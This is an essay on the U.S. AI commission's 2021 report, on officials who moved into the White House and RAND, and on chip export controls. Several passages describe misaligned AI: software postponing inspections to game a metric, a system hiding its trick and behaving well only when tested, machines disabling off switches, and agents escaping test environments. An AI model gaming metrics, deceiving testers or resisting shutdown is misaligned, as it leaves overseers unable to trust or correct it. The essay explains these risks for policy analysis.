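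The largest danger in the chapter is an unintended war. One side's weapon may malfunction, or two sides' systems may interact in untested ways, and a government may mistake the result for a deliberate attack. Because machines act quickly, officials have less time to calm things down. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, opened a CNAS (2021) panel discussion with this chapter the week the report was released. The commissioners had drawn on his work with Michael Horowitz in proposing an agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, on encounters between autonomous systems. They also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would keep systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person intervened.

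The commissioners wanted the United States to declare publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but a government that believed them would have less reason to automate its own launch decisions. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate such decisions, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant to say that Beijing would make the promise. The commissioners still wanted AI to help detect launches and filter out false alarms.

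The phrase "loss of control" appears in chapter 4, in a recommendation on keeping autonomous weapons from spreading. The commissioners wanted features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon, and compared them to the nuclear weapon locks whose technology Washington shared with Moscow in the 1970s. Their main fear here was that the wrong people would get hold of a weapon. In a footnote, they added that an AI system might escalate a conflict by accident, and acknowledged that nobody knew whether an equivalent lock for AI existed.

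### Unreliable and misaligned systems

Suppose an army uses software to schedule truck maintenance, and engineers train it to maximize the share of trucks listed as fit on the last day of each month. If the software learned from trucks in Germany and misses worn brakes in the desert, it is unreliable. Misalignment is a different problem, which would arise if the software learned to postpone inspections until the first of the month so that faults never appeared in the count. The army wanted trucks that run, but the software would be skillfully raising the count instead, whatever the climate.

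Most of the remedies in chapter 7 would catch only the unreliable software. Stress tests in heat and dust would expose the missed brakes, but the software that delays inspections would pass the tests. Components that check incoming data would find nothing wrong, because the data are accurate. An anomaly monitor would record a steady, excellent score. Common performance metrics would not help if the software has learned to exploit them.

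A few remedies would help with both. Interpretability research might let engineers see that the software was tracking the date of the count. The commissioners described the purpose of this research broadly, as showing whether systems are "operating as intended". They also wanted employees to have a way to raise concerns, which a mechanic might use to report that trucks listed as fit kept breaking down. The rule on nuclear launch limits the harm any system can do, whatever is wrong with it.

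More capable software would be harder to catch. If it could predict that officers would change the schedule once they understood it, it could also protect its score by hiding the trick. It might then behave well whenever it expected a test, so passing tests would show little about how it behaves the rest of the time. At this point misalignment can become loss of control, and the commissioners' testing program had no way to deal with that.

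Developers now commonly treat the two problems separately. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divided the severe risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Under that division, chapters 4 and 7 of the commission's report are mostly about mistakes and misuse, with some attention to the structural risk of an accidental war.

### The call for alignment research

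On page 36 of the final report, in the chapter on AI in context, the commissioners acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment. At least one early reader thought this was among the first such calls from a leading government.

The commissioners seem to have added this call late, since it is missing from the January version of their passage on general AI. It had little effect on the rest of their plan. In the summary of chapter 7, they recommend research on security, robustness, interpretability, teamwork between people and machines, and testing, and their funding table has no line for alignment.

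In a footnote to the chapter on AI in context, NSCAI lists examples of machine learning's limits: models can absorb and amplify bias, are hard to interpret, handle only narrow tasks, and need large amounts of labeled data. The list leaves out reward hacking, the researchers' term for earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted, as the truck software does.

### What others had published by early 2021

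The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Officials could dismiss this extreme case as speculation about a distant future.

They would have found it harder to dismiss *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. The paper describes five problems that could arise in ordinary machine learning. One is the brittleness that worried the commissioners. Another is reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might disable its vision. A third is supervising a system when people have time to check only a little of its work.

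Later that year, OpenAI's researchers published a real case of reward hacking. They had trained a program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, crashing into other boats and never finishing. It scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, argued that an off switch may not be enough, because a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch. It cannot achieve the objective once it is turned off. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they would have a reason to accept correction. His argument applies to the Pentagon's principle that people must be able to deactivate AI.

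Researchers disagreed about what form the danger would take. A 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute predicted that agents able to rewrite themselves would become less useful as they became easier to build, because other systems would probably already have superintelligent abilities. It still expected those abilities to bring new risks.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, even wrote a version for defense officials, *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority does not guarantee security, because complex new technologies also expose the country that leads in them to accidents and unintended effects. CNAS, which Work had once run, published the paper, whose subtitle begins "Managing Loss of Control". In March 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded, published an introduction to AI safety that separates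 robustness from specification, the problem of telling a system what one actually wants. Its paper on AI accidents came out in July, too late for the commissioners to use.

### Who could have raised it

Alignment researchers contacted the commission. In October 2020, the Future of Life Institute (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at the University of California, Berkeley, submitted a joint comment. Among other things, they asked the commissioners to include pandemics and other "non-traditional" threats in their main work. Another submission, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), responded to the commission's responsible-AI practices and drew on a workshop from the previous September.

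At least one commissioner knew the subject well. Horvitz had convened a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 to discuss the field's long-term future, and his 2014 plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford listed loss of control among its topics. In 2015 he and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wrote about a "sorcerer's apprentice" problem, in which a machine does what people literally asked for instead of what they meant, as the truck software does. Matheny had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Either of them might have asked for the sentence on page 36, but this is a guess.

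In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper asked in Vox whether racing to build AI would compromise safety. In chapter 4 of its report, NSCAI warned that competition could push countries to field untested systems and leave people less time to oversee them. But the commissioners expected this mainly of Russia and China, and trusted American procedures to prevent it at home. Danzig argued that good procedures in one country do not protect it from technologies that several countries are rushing to use.

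### Why the commissioners wrote so little about it

The mandate from Congress is only part of the reason. It emphasized advancing AI, which helps explain the commissioners' tone, but it also allowed them to study risks and general systems.

The commissioners' belief that general AI was decades away probably mattered more. Loss of control in Bostrom's sense requires machines much more capable than any that existed in 2021, and a commission with two years to work could reasonably leave it to others. But that belief was a poor reason to neglect reward hacking, which had already occurred in a program playing a simple boat-racing game.

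The agencies that would use the report also shaped it. A Pentagon program manager who read that software might fail in the desert could order a test there, but could do little with a warning about misaligned goals, because researchers had no finished method for preventing them. The opening of chapter 7 supports this explanation, since it presents safety as something that leaders, operators and Congress would demand before accepting AI.

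The commissioners may also have feared seeming speculative, though the evidence is indirect. In their draft, they credited Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, with comparing AI to electricity. Ng had said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The commissioners needed votes in Congress, so they had reason to avoid a subject that prominent researchers mocked. But this fear was probably not decisive, since they added a call for alignment research to the final text.

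The commission's priorities were defensible. In 2021 the armed forces mostly used AI for narrow jobs such as recognizing objects in images, and software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can get people killed even if it has no goals of its own. The commissioners had practical remedies for such errors. The research they wanted on interpretability and testing would also have helped people working on alignment.

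This defense is weaker for the parts of the report about the more distant future. The commissioners wanted a huge increase in spending on AI research, including some for work toward more human-like systems. A small program on keeping such systems under control would have cost almost nothing by comparison. It might have produced some results by October 2023, when Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the risk of AI evading human control into federal policy, or by 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments.

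## People who moved from the commission era into the White House and RAND

Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, started working in the White House about seven months before the commission closed in October 2021. In 2022 he took over RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, and under him it has built a large program on AGI. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who also worked on technology policy under Biden, had worked at a think tank that Matheny founded but never belonged to the commission.

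### Jason Matheny

Matheny worked for Oxford University and the World Bank before he joined IARPA and became its director, according to the U.S. Congress's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). In January 2019 he launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already put him on the commission, as Matheny (2023) recalled in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. He ran the center while serving on the commission, whose draft used the center's figures on foreign students.

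Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021, the month the commissioners approved their final report. CSET's website lists him as deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on research. The commissioners had wanted a new White House council to join research and security policy. Matheny's appointment gave part of that job to one person without requiring a new law.

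He left in June 2022 and succeeded Michael Rich as president of RAND on 5 July (Edwards, 2022). RAND's *Leadership* page still listed him as president in July 2026.

### From the Georgetown center to the National Security Council

Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar, was on CSET's founding team and directed its project on AI and cyber operations. Matheny brought him into the White House, according to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI, and in 2025 he joined the faculty of Johns Hopkins University.

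Chhabra wrote speeches for a defense secretary and worked on the NSC staff before becoming a senior fellow at the center, according to CSET's *Tarun Chhabra*. He returned to the NSC in 2021 and stayed until 2025, eventually taking the coordinator's title that Matheny had held. The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading policy development on export controls and on investment to and from China. By February 2026 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). In Senate testimony for Anthropic, previewed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, he faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly to extend the American lead, although he had coordinated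 much of that policy himself.

Khan wrote some of the center's main studies of how the world makes AI chips. He then worked on the same subject at the NSC and the Commerce Department, and by late 2025 he was writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

CSET continued without them. Helen Toner, who helped found the center after working for its main funder, became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to its announcement. She held the permanent post by July 2026.

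### Commission staff who entered government

Federal agencies often lend employees to other public bodies for a year or two, an arrangement called a detail. Some of the commission's staff were on detail from federal departments, and they took its proposals with them when they returned to their own agencies.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles went from the commission's staff to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. There she co-chaired the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing power for researchers that the commissioners had recommended. Chris McGuire, a career official who had also worked on the commission's staff, was the NSC's deputy senior director for technology from 2022 to 2024. He coordinated government policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*, and is now a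 senior fellow at the council. Others stayed outside government and followed the commission's executive director, Bajraktari, to SCSP, whose staff also includes people from the Georgetown center.

### The Georgetown center's funder

Open Philanthropy made CSET possible with a founding grant of $55 million over five years. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to almost $102 million. The foundation, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

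Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its staff thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. They took this view from Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, the 2018 paper on losing control of complex technologies, and had also paid for outreach about it. They described Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks" and hoped the center would train people for important policy jobs. The foundation thus chose a commissioner to correct the emphasis on technological superiority that Congress had written into the commission's mandate.

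The foundation also wrote that it worried the center might draw attention to AI too early and cause harmful regulation, and that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left after two years, but the foundation still gave the center the $38.9 million in August 2021.

### Fellowships and borrowed professors

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying them. Matheny used it to hire Buchanan. According to records the Washington Examiner obtained, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although critics point out that the center he came from depended almost entirely on one donor, who had also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

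Buchanan told the newspaper that he "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the law to hire AI experts.

Donors could use fellowships to help place people in policy jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, trains people with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. It then helps them find one- or two-year positions in Senate offices, committees, departments and think tanks, including RAND, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

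In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (summarized in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI, and the three senators closest to him on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI developers, had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

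Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward distant dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued to Politico that only a few rich firms could meet licensing requirements, so a licensing system would protect the companies in Open Philanthropy's network. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, replied that Horizon was a separate organization, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. He said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity.

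The reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked. It shows much less about what they changed, since a senator can reject the text a fellow drafts. Larger interests were also lobbying the federal government. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on it in 2022, though this covered all subjects and not only AI. Like Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the commission's chairman, had people inside the government. It indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office, as Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides*.

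### RAND and the executive order on AI

Politico wrote about the network again in December 2023, in an article by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, drew on the article in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. By Cruz's account, Matheny had acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND helped with it. A RAND spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico's sources said that RAND's staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

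RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday defended this as normal work for an organization that studies important topics and shares the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Think tanks often send draft text to officials, and the dispute was mainly about who had paid for the expertise.

Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training program in technology policy and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million that October, the month Biden signed the order, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The two grants came to less than 5 percent of RAND's yearly revenue, which ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* put at more than $350 million. Their influence was probably larger than their share of revenue, because Matheny could spend them as he chose, while government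 clients usually choose the subjects of the studies they buy. The foundation later gave him $14 million, which he assigned to biosecurity, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The five grants total $38.5 million.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of five trustees who oversee Anthropic. Matheny had already stepped down in December 2023, according to Anthropic to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was a trustee while RAND was advising on the order, so he did have a conflict of interest at that time.

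### What RAND has published on advanced AI

RAND's most practical work in this field is on protecting model weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND cataloged 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier's software. They described five levels of security, ranging from one that could stop an amateur to one that could resist a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. They doubted that any company could reach the highest level soon without the government's help. RAND's security researchers still work on the subject, which *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists among the center's research areas.

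The work on AGI came largely from Jim Mitre, who had directed the 2018 National Defense Strategy at the Pentagon and later helped set up the CDAO. In February 2025 he and Joel Predd, an engineer, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They warned that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift power among countries more gradually, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human interests, or cause a war because governments feared how a rival would use it. The commissioners had covered some of these risks but had not treated AI with its own aims as a problem for defense planners.

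Mitre and Predd mainly argued that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Mitre gave two examples in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project might secure an American lead but push China to race harder. A moratorium might keep an uncontrollable system from escaping, but a rival that ignored it could pull ahead. Mitre and Predd did not predict whether or when AGI would arrive. Mitre thought technologists were "a little out of their depth" on security, and that many security officials did not know where the technology was going.

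RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative took up these questions with funding from RAND's own income and from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous at all. Sarah Kreps argued that the greatest danger is a long period in which no government knows how far its rivals have come, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage answered that the race already leads companies to neglect safety, and that the consequences will get worse as the models improve. James Fearon doubted that AGI could let any country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike,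 because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons.

### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

The initiative also runs crisis games called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one scenario. Participants acted out a White House meeting, with someone playing the national security adviser. They discussed options their imaginary staffs had prepared and agreed on a recommendation to the president.

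In the first turn, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next, a leading American company asked for direct government support because its model had reached what the company considered AGI.

Participants could not tell whether either claim was true. A 12-month deadline might be realistic or a boast, and the company had an obvious interest in declaring success. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to assess quickly whether arriving first would bring a lasting advantage. To speed up American developers, they often suggested investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data.

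Their advice depended on what they feared most and how they defined AGI. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, while those who worried mainly about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought of AGI as something that would give its first owner a decisive advantage believed there was little time, and recommended steps that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The missing definition in the 2025 defense act therefore matters, because officials who disagree about what AGI is may also disagree about whether they are in an emergency.

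Six runs of an invented crisis are better evidence of what officials would need to know than of what a real president would do, which they cannot predict. The commissioners' program of data, networks and trained staff would have provided little of the information those officials would need.

RAND researchers have since argued against treating AGI as a race with a single winner. In April 2026, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller proposed that the United States should compete but give priority to avoiding war and disaster along the way. They explained the idea that September in RAND's *AGI Rideout*. They think fear that a rival is about to win could provoke a conflict, even if the rival could never have won.

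By March 2026, RAND had a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), which announced RAND's new head of global risks, listed it beside the organization's China center. Chorev, a former State Department planner, said in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) that emerging powers would fall further behind because none had all the inputs for frontier AI, which he listed as chips, compute, capital, talent and energy. Talent came fourth in his list, though the commissioners had put it above every other element.

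### Which policies these people changed

The best evidence of direct influence concerns Executive Order 14110, because RAND confirmed that it had made recommendations. Cruz added that the order contained all six proposals that Jeff Alstott, a RAND center director, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Biden signed the order less than six weeks later and officials had probably written much of it by the time Alstott spoke. He may have been recommending in public what the White House had already accepted. Cruz also wanted to discredit the order, which he considered a plan to control speech. RAND probably helped to write the reporting rules in section 4, but an order on AI would very likely have come without it, because ChatGPT had made the subject urgent and many other officials were working on it. Pirate Wires, an online technology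 magazine, traced 35 former Biden staff members who had some role in AI policy.

The evidence that these people shaped the chip export controls is mostly their job descriptions. Chhabra led the policy, Khan had studied the supply chain for years, and the news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects". But Thomas Krueger, who has no known tie to the Georgetown center or the commission, also worked on export policy for AI and semiconductors at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from many advanced chips. Some tightening was therefore likely under any president. People who had studied the supply chain probably influenced which chips and machines the rules covered, and how soon.

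Khan and his colleagues at the center were publishing on chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so the dates count against the suggestion that these officials restricted chips for Anthropic's benefit. As the Washington Examiner itself acknowledged, donors may have funded people who already held these views. The money then helped those people to be heard.

The path from the commission to the National AI Research Resource is easier to follow. The commissioners recommended the resource, and in the defense act for 2021 Congress ordered a task force to plan it. A former commission staff member helped lead that task force. Universities had also been asking for something similar, but the commission gave Congress a proposal that was ready to use.

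The commissioners wanted Washington and Beijing to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make such decisions. Officials and scholars in several countries had urged the same step, so the similarity alone does not show that the commission caused the agreement. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) treats the agreement as a possible basis for talks on AGI.

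The turn toward AGI also continued after all four men had left the White House. Congress passed its section on AGI in December 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Trump issued his own orders on advanced AI in 2026. RAND published on AGI throughout this time, and legislators may have used its work, but laws seldom cite the studies behind them.

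## From talent to compute: the chip export controls of 2022 and after

The commissioners ranked talent above every other element of AI, but two chapters of their final report already treat hardware as a way to hold back a rival. The microelectronics chapter set a goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chips. A generation is a manufacturing step that fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon, and it usually takes two or three years. Regulators had long tried to keep China's chip industry that far behind, and the commissioners wanted to make this formal policy, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The commissioners also proposed a 40 percent tax credit for chipmaking tools.

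The American lead depended on factories in Taiwan. When the report came out, Work said that if China absorbed the island, the United States could go from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind", a remark that the consulting firm WestExec reproduced.

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, the detailed plan for its chapter on technology protection, says that controls on algorithms would probably fail because algorithms are so widely available, but that controls on certain hardware could succeed. Its main target is photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It recommends that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny, as a rule, licenses to sell China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, and the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China bought 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between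 2014 and 2018, and none of the largest makers were Chinese. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* adds that controls should slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries.

The commissioners were much more cautious about finished AI chips. They would have let American firms keep selling them to China if the firms certified that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses and reported their sales every quarter. They feared that broader controls would hurt American chipmakers. The certificates would apply only to chips above a performance threshold, which the Commerce Department would raise as chips improved. The October 2022 rule used the same kind of threshold to stop sales altogether.

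The commissioners also noted that many allies lacked the legal power to impose controls on their own. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that allies generally could control advanced chips and related equipment, though often with less far-reaching tools than America's. Legal limits were therefore not the only reason some of them held back.

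### Why compute became the lever

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data and compute together. It was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Those small cuts mattered because some of the paper's curves held over a range of more than ten million to one, and because GPT-3 showed a few months later that a lower loss could bring new abilities.

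The paper was about engineering, but its findings suggested a reason to restrict chip exports. If more compute reliably makes models better, a country that cannot get compute will fall behind, however good its researchers are.

Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which CSET published in August 2020, gave officials a simple way to think about modern AI: machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. A government that thinks algorithms matter most will compete for researchers, one that puts data first will worry about who can collect it, and one that puts computing power first will look at the supply of chips.

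Compute is easier to block than talent, algorithms or data. Researchers can move home, anyone can read a published algorithm, and datasets can be copied. Each chip can go to only one buyer, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Few companies make the machines that produce chips. Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote in a Brookings Institution paper that only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon sold the photolithography equipment needed to make all but fairly old chips, and that only ASML made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. China produced about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment.

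One weakness of this argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language performance halves about every eight months. A country under export controls can therefore reach today's abilities later, with fewer chips. But the leading country can use the same algorithms on more chips, so controls may preserve its lead even though they cannot keep any particular ability out of China permanently.

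### Three steps in two months

On 9 August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training, along with a 25 percent tax credit. The commission had proposed less for grants and research, $35 billion, but a larger tax credit of 40 percent. Companies that took the grants had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

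On 16 September, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, went beyond the commission's goal in a speech at a conference held by SCSP, the commission's successor. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Three weeks later the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip sales to China. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* describes how the department had until then required licenses for many chip technologies but approved most applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters could expect to be refused licenses for most advanced AI chips. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and parts for Chinese supercomputers. It covered many chips made abroad with American technology,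 so Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, could not avoid it by shipping directly from the Taiwanese factories that make its chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 rule by citing nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and surveillance. These were close to the commission's concerns, and the bureau treated AI mainly as a way to improve weapons and spying. When it revised the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau wrote about Chinese companies training "their AI models" in data centers abroad.

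The commissioners had wanted outside experts to review every such rule in advance. They complained that one expert committee had not met between June 2018 and May 2020. In 2022 the bureau did consult its technical committees but issued the rule before asking for public comment. It later explained that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and buy the equipment it was trying to withhold.

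### The arithmetic of the thresholds

A chip needed a license under the 2022 rule if its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing score reached 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the multiplication makes the two speeds comparable. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800.

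Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but needed no license because its links carried only 400 gigabytes per second.

The bureau had included link speed in the controls because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave some of them idle. But the A800 kept its full processing speed, and engineers could partly make up for the slower links by organizing the work differently.

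In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about links. It named the score total processing performance, or TPP, and required a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to stop customers from combining many small chips that each scored below that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. Sellers of somewhat weaker chips had to notify the bureau and could ship if it did not object. This rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

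Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, also just under the limit.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Score | Link speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | License needed | License needed |
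| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No license | License needed |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No license | No license |

The thresholds did not cover memory speed, which is the H20's strength. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so a chip with fast memory can run models well even if it is slow at training them. This became more important from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China.

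### The diffusion rule and model weights

The 2023 revision extended the license requirement to many countries that might pass chips on to China, and to Chinese-owned companies worldwide. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau issued the much broader AI diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to American models and chips. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo would have stayed cut off. Most others would have had a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, unless their companies qualified for exceptions.

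The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. Without such a control, a company could train a model on American chips in a permitted country and send it to China over the internet. The commissioners had recognized this danger in their blueprint, writing that stealing a trained model gives the thief "a final product", but they had asked only for better cybersecurity at universities and laboratories.

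Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and foreign partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau formally rescinded it and also removed the control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

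### Selling chips to China again

The Trump administration reversed its decision on the H20 in July 2025. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to make them dependent on American technology. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip, partly on security grounds.

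On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. This was a much larger change, because the H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now review license applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and exporters had to show that the sales would not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.

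Some senators had wanted to write a similar protection into law. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the 2025 defense bill, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill. A future administration can therefore drop the existing protection without asking Congress.

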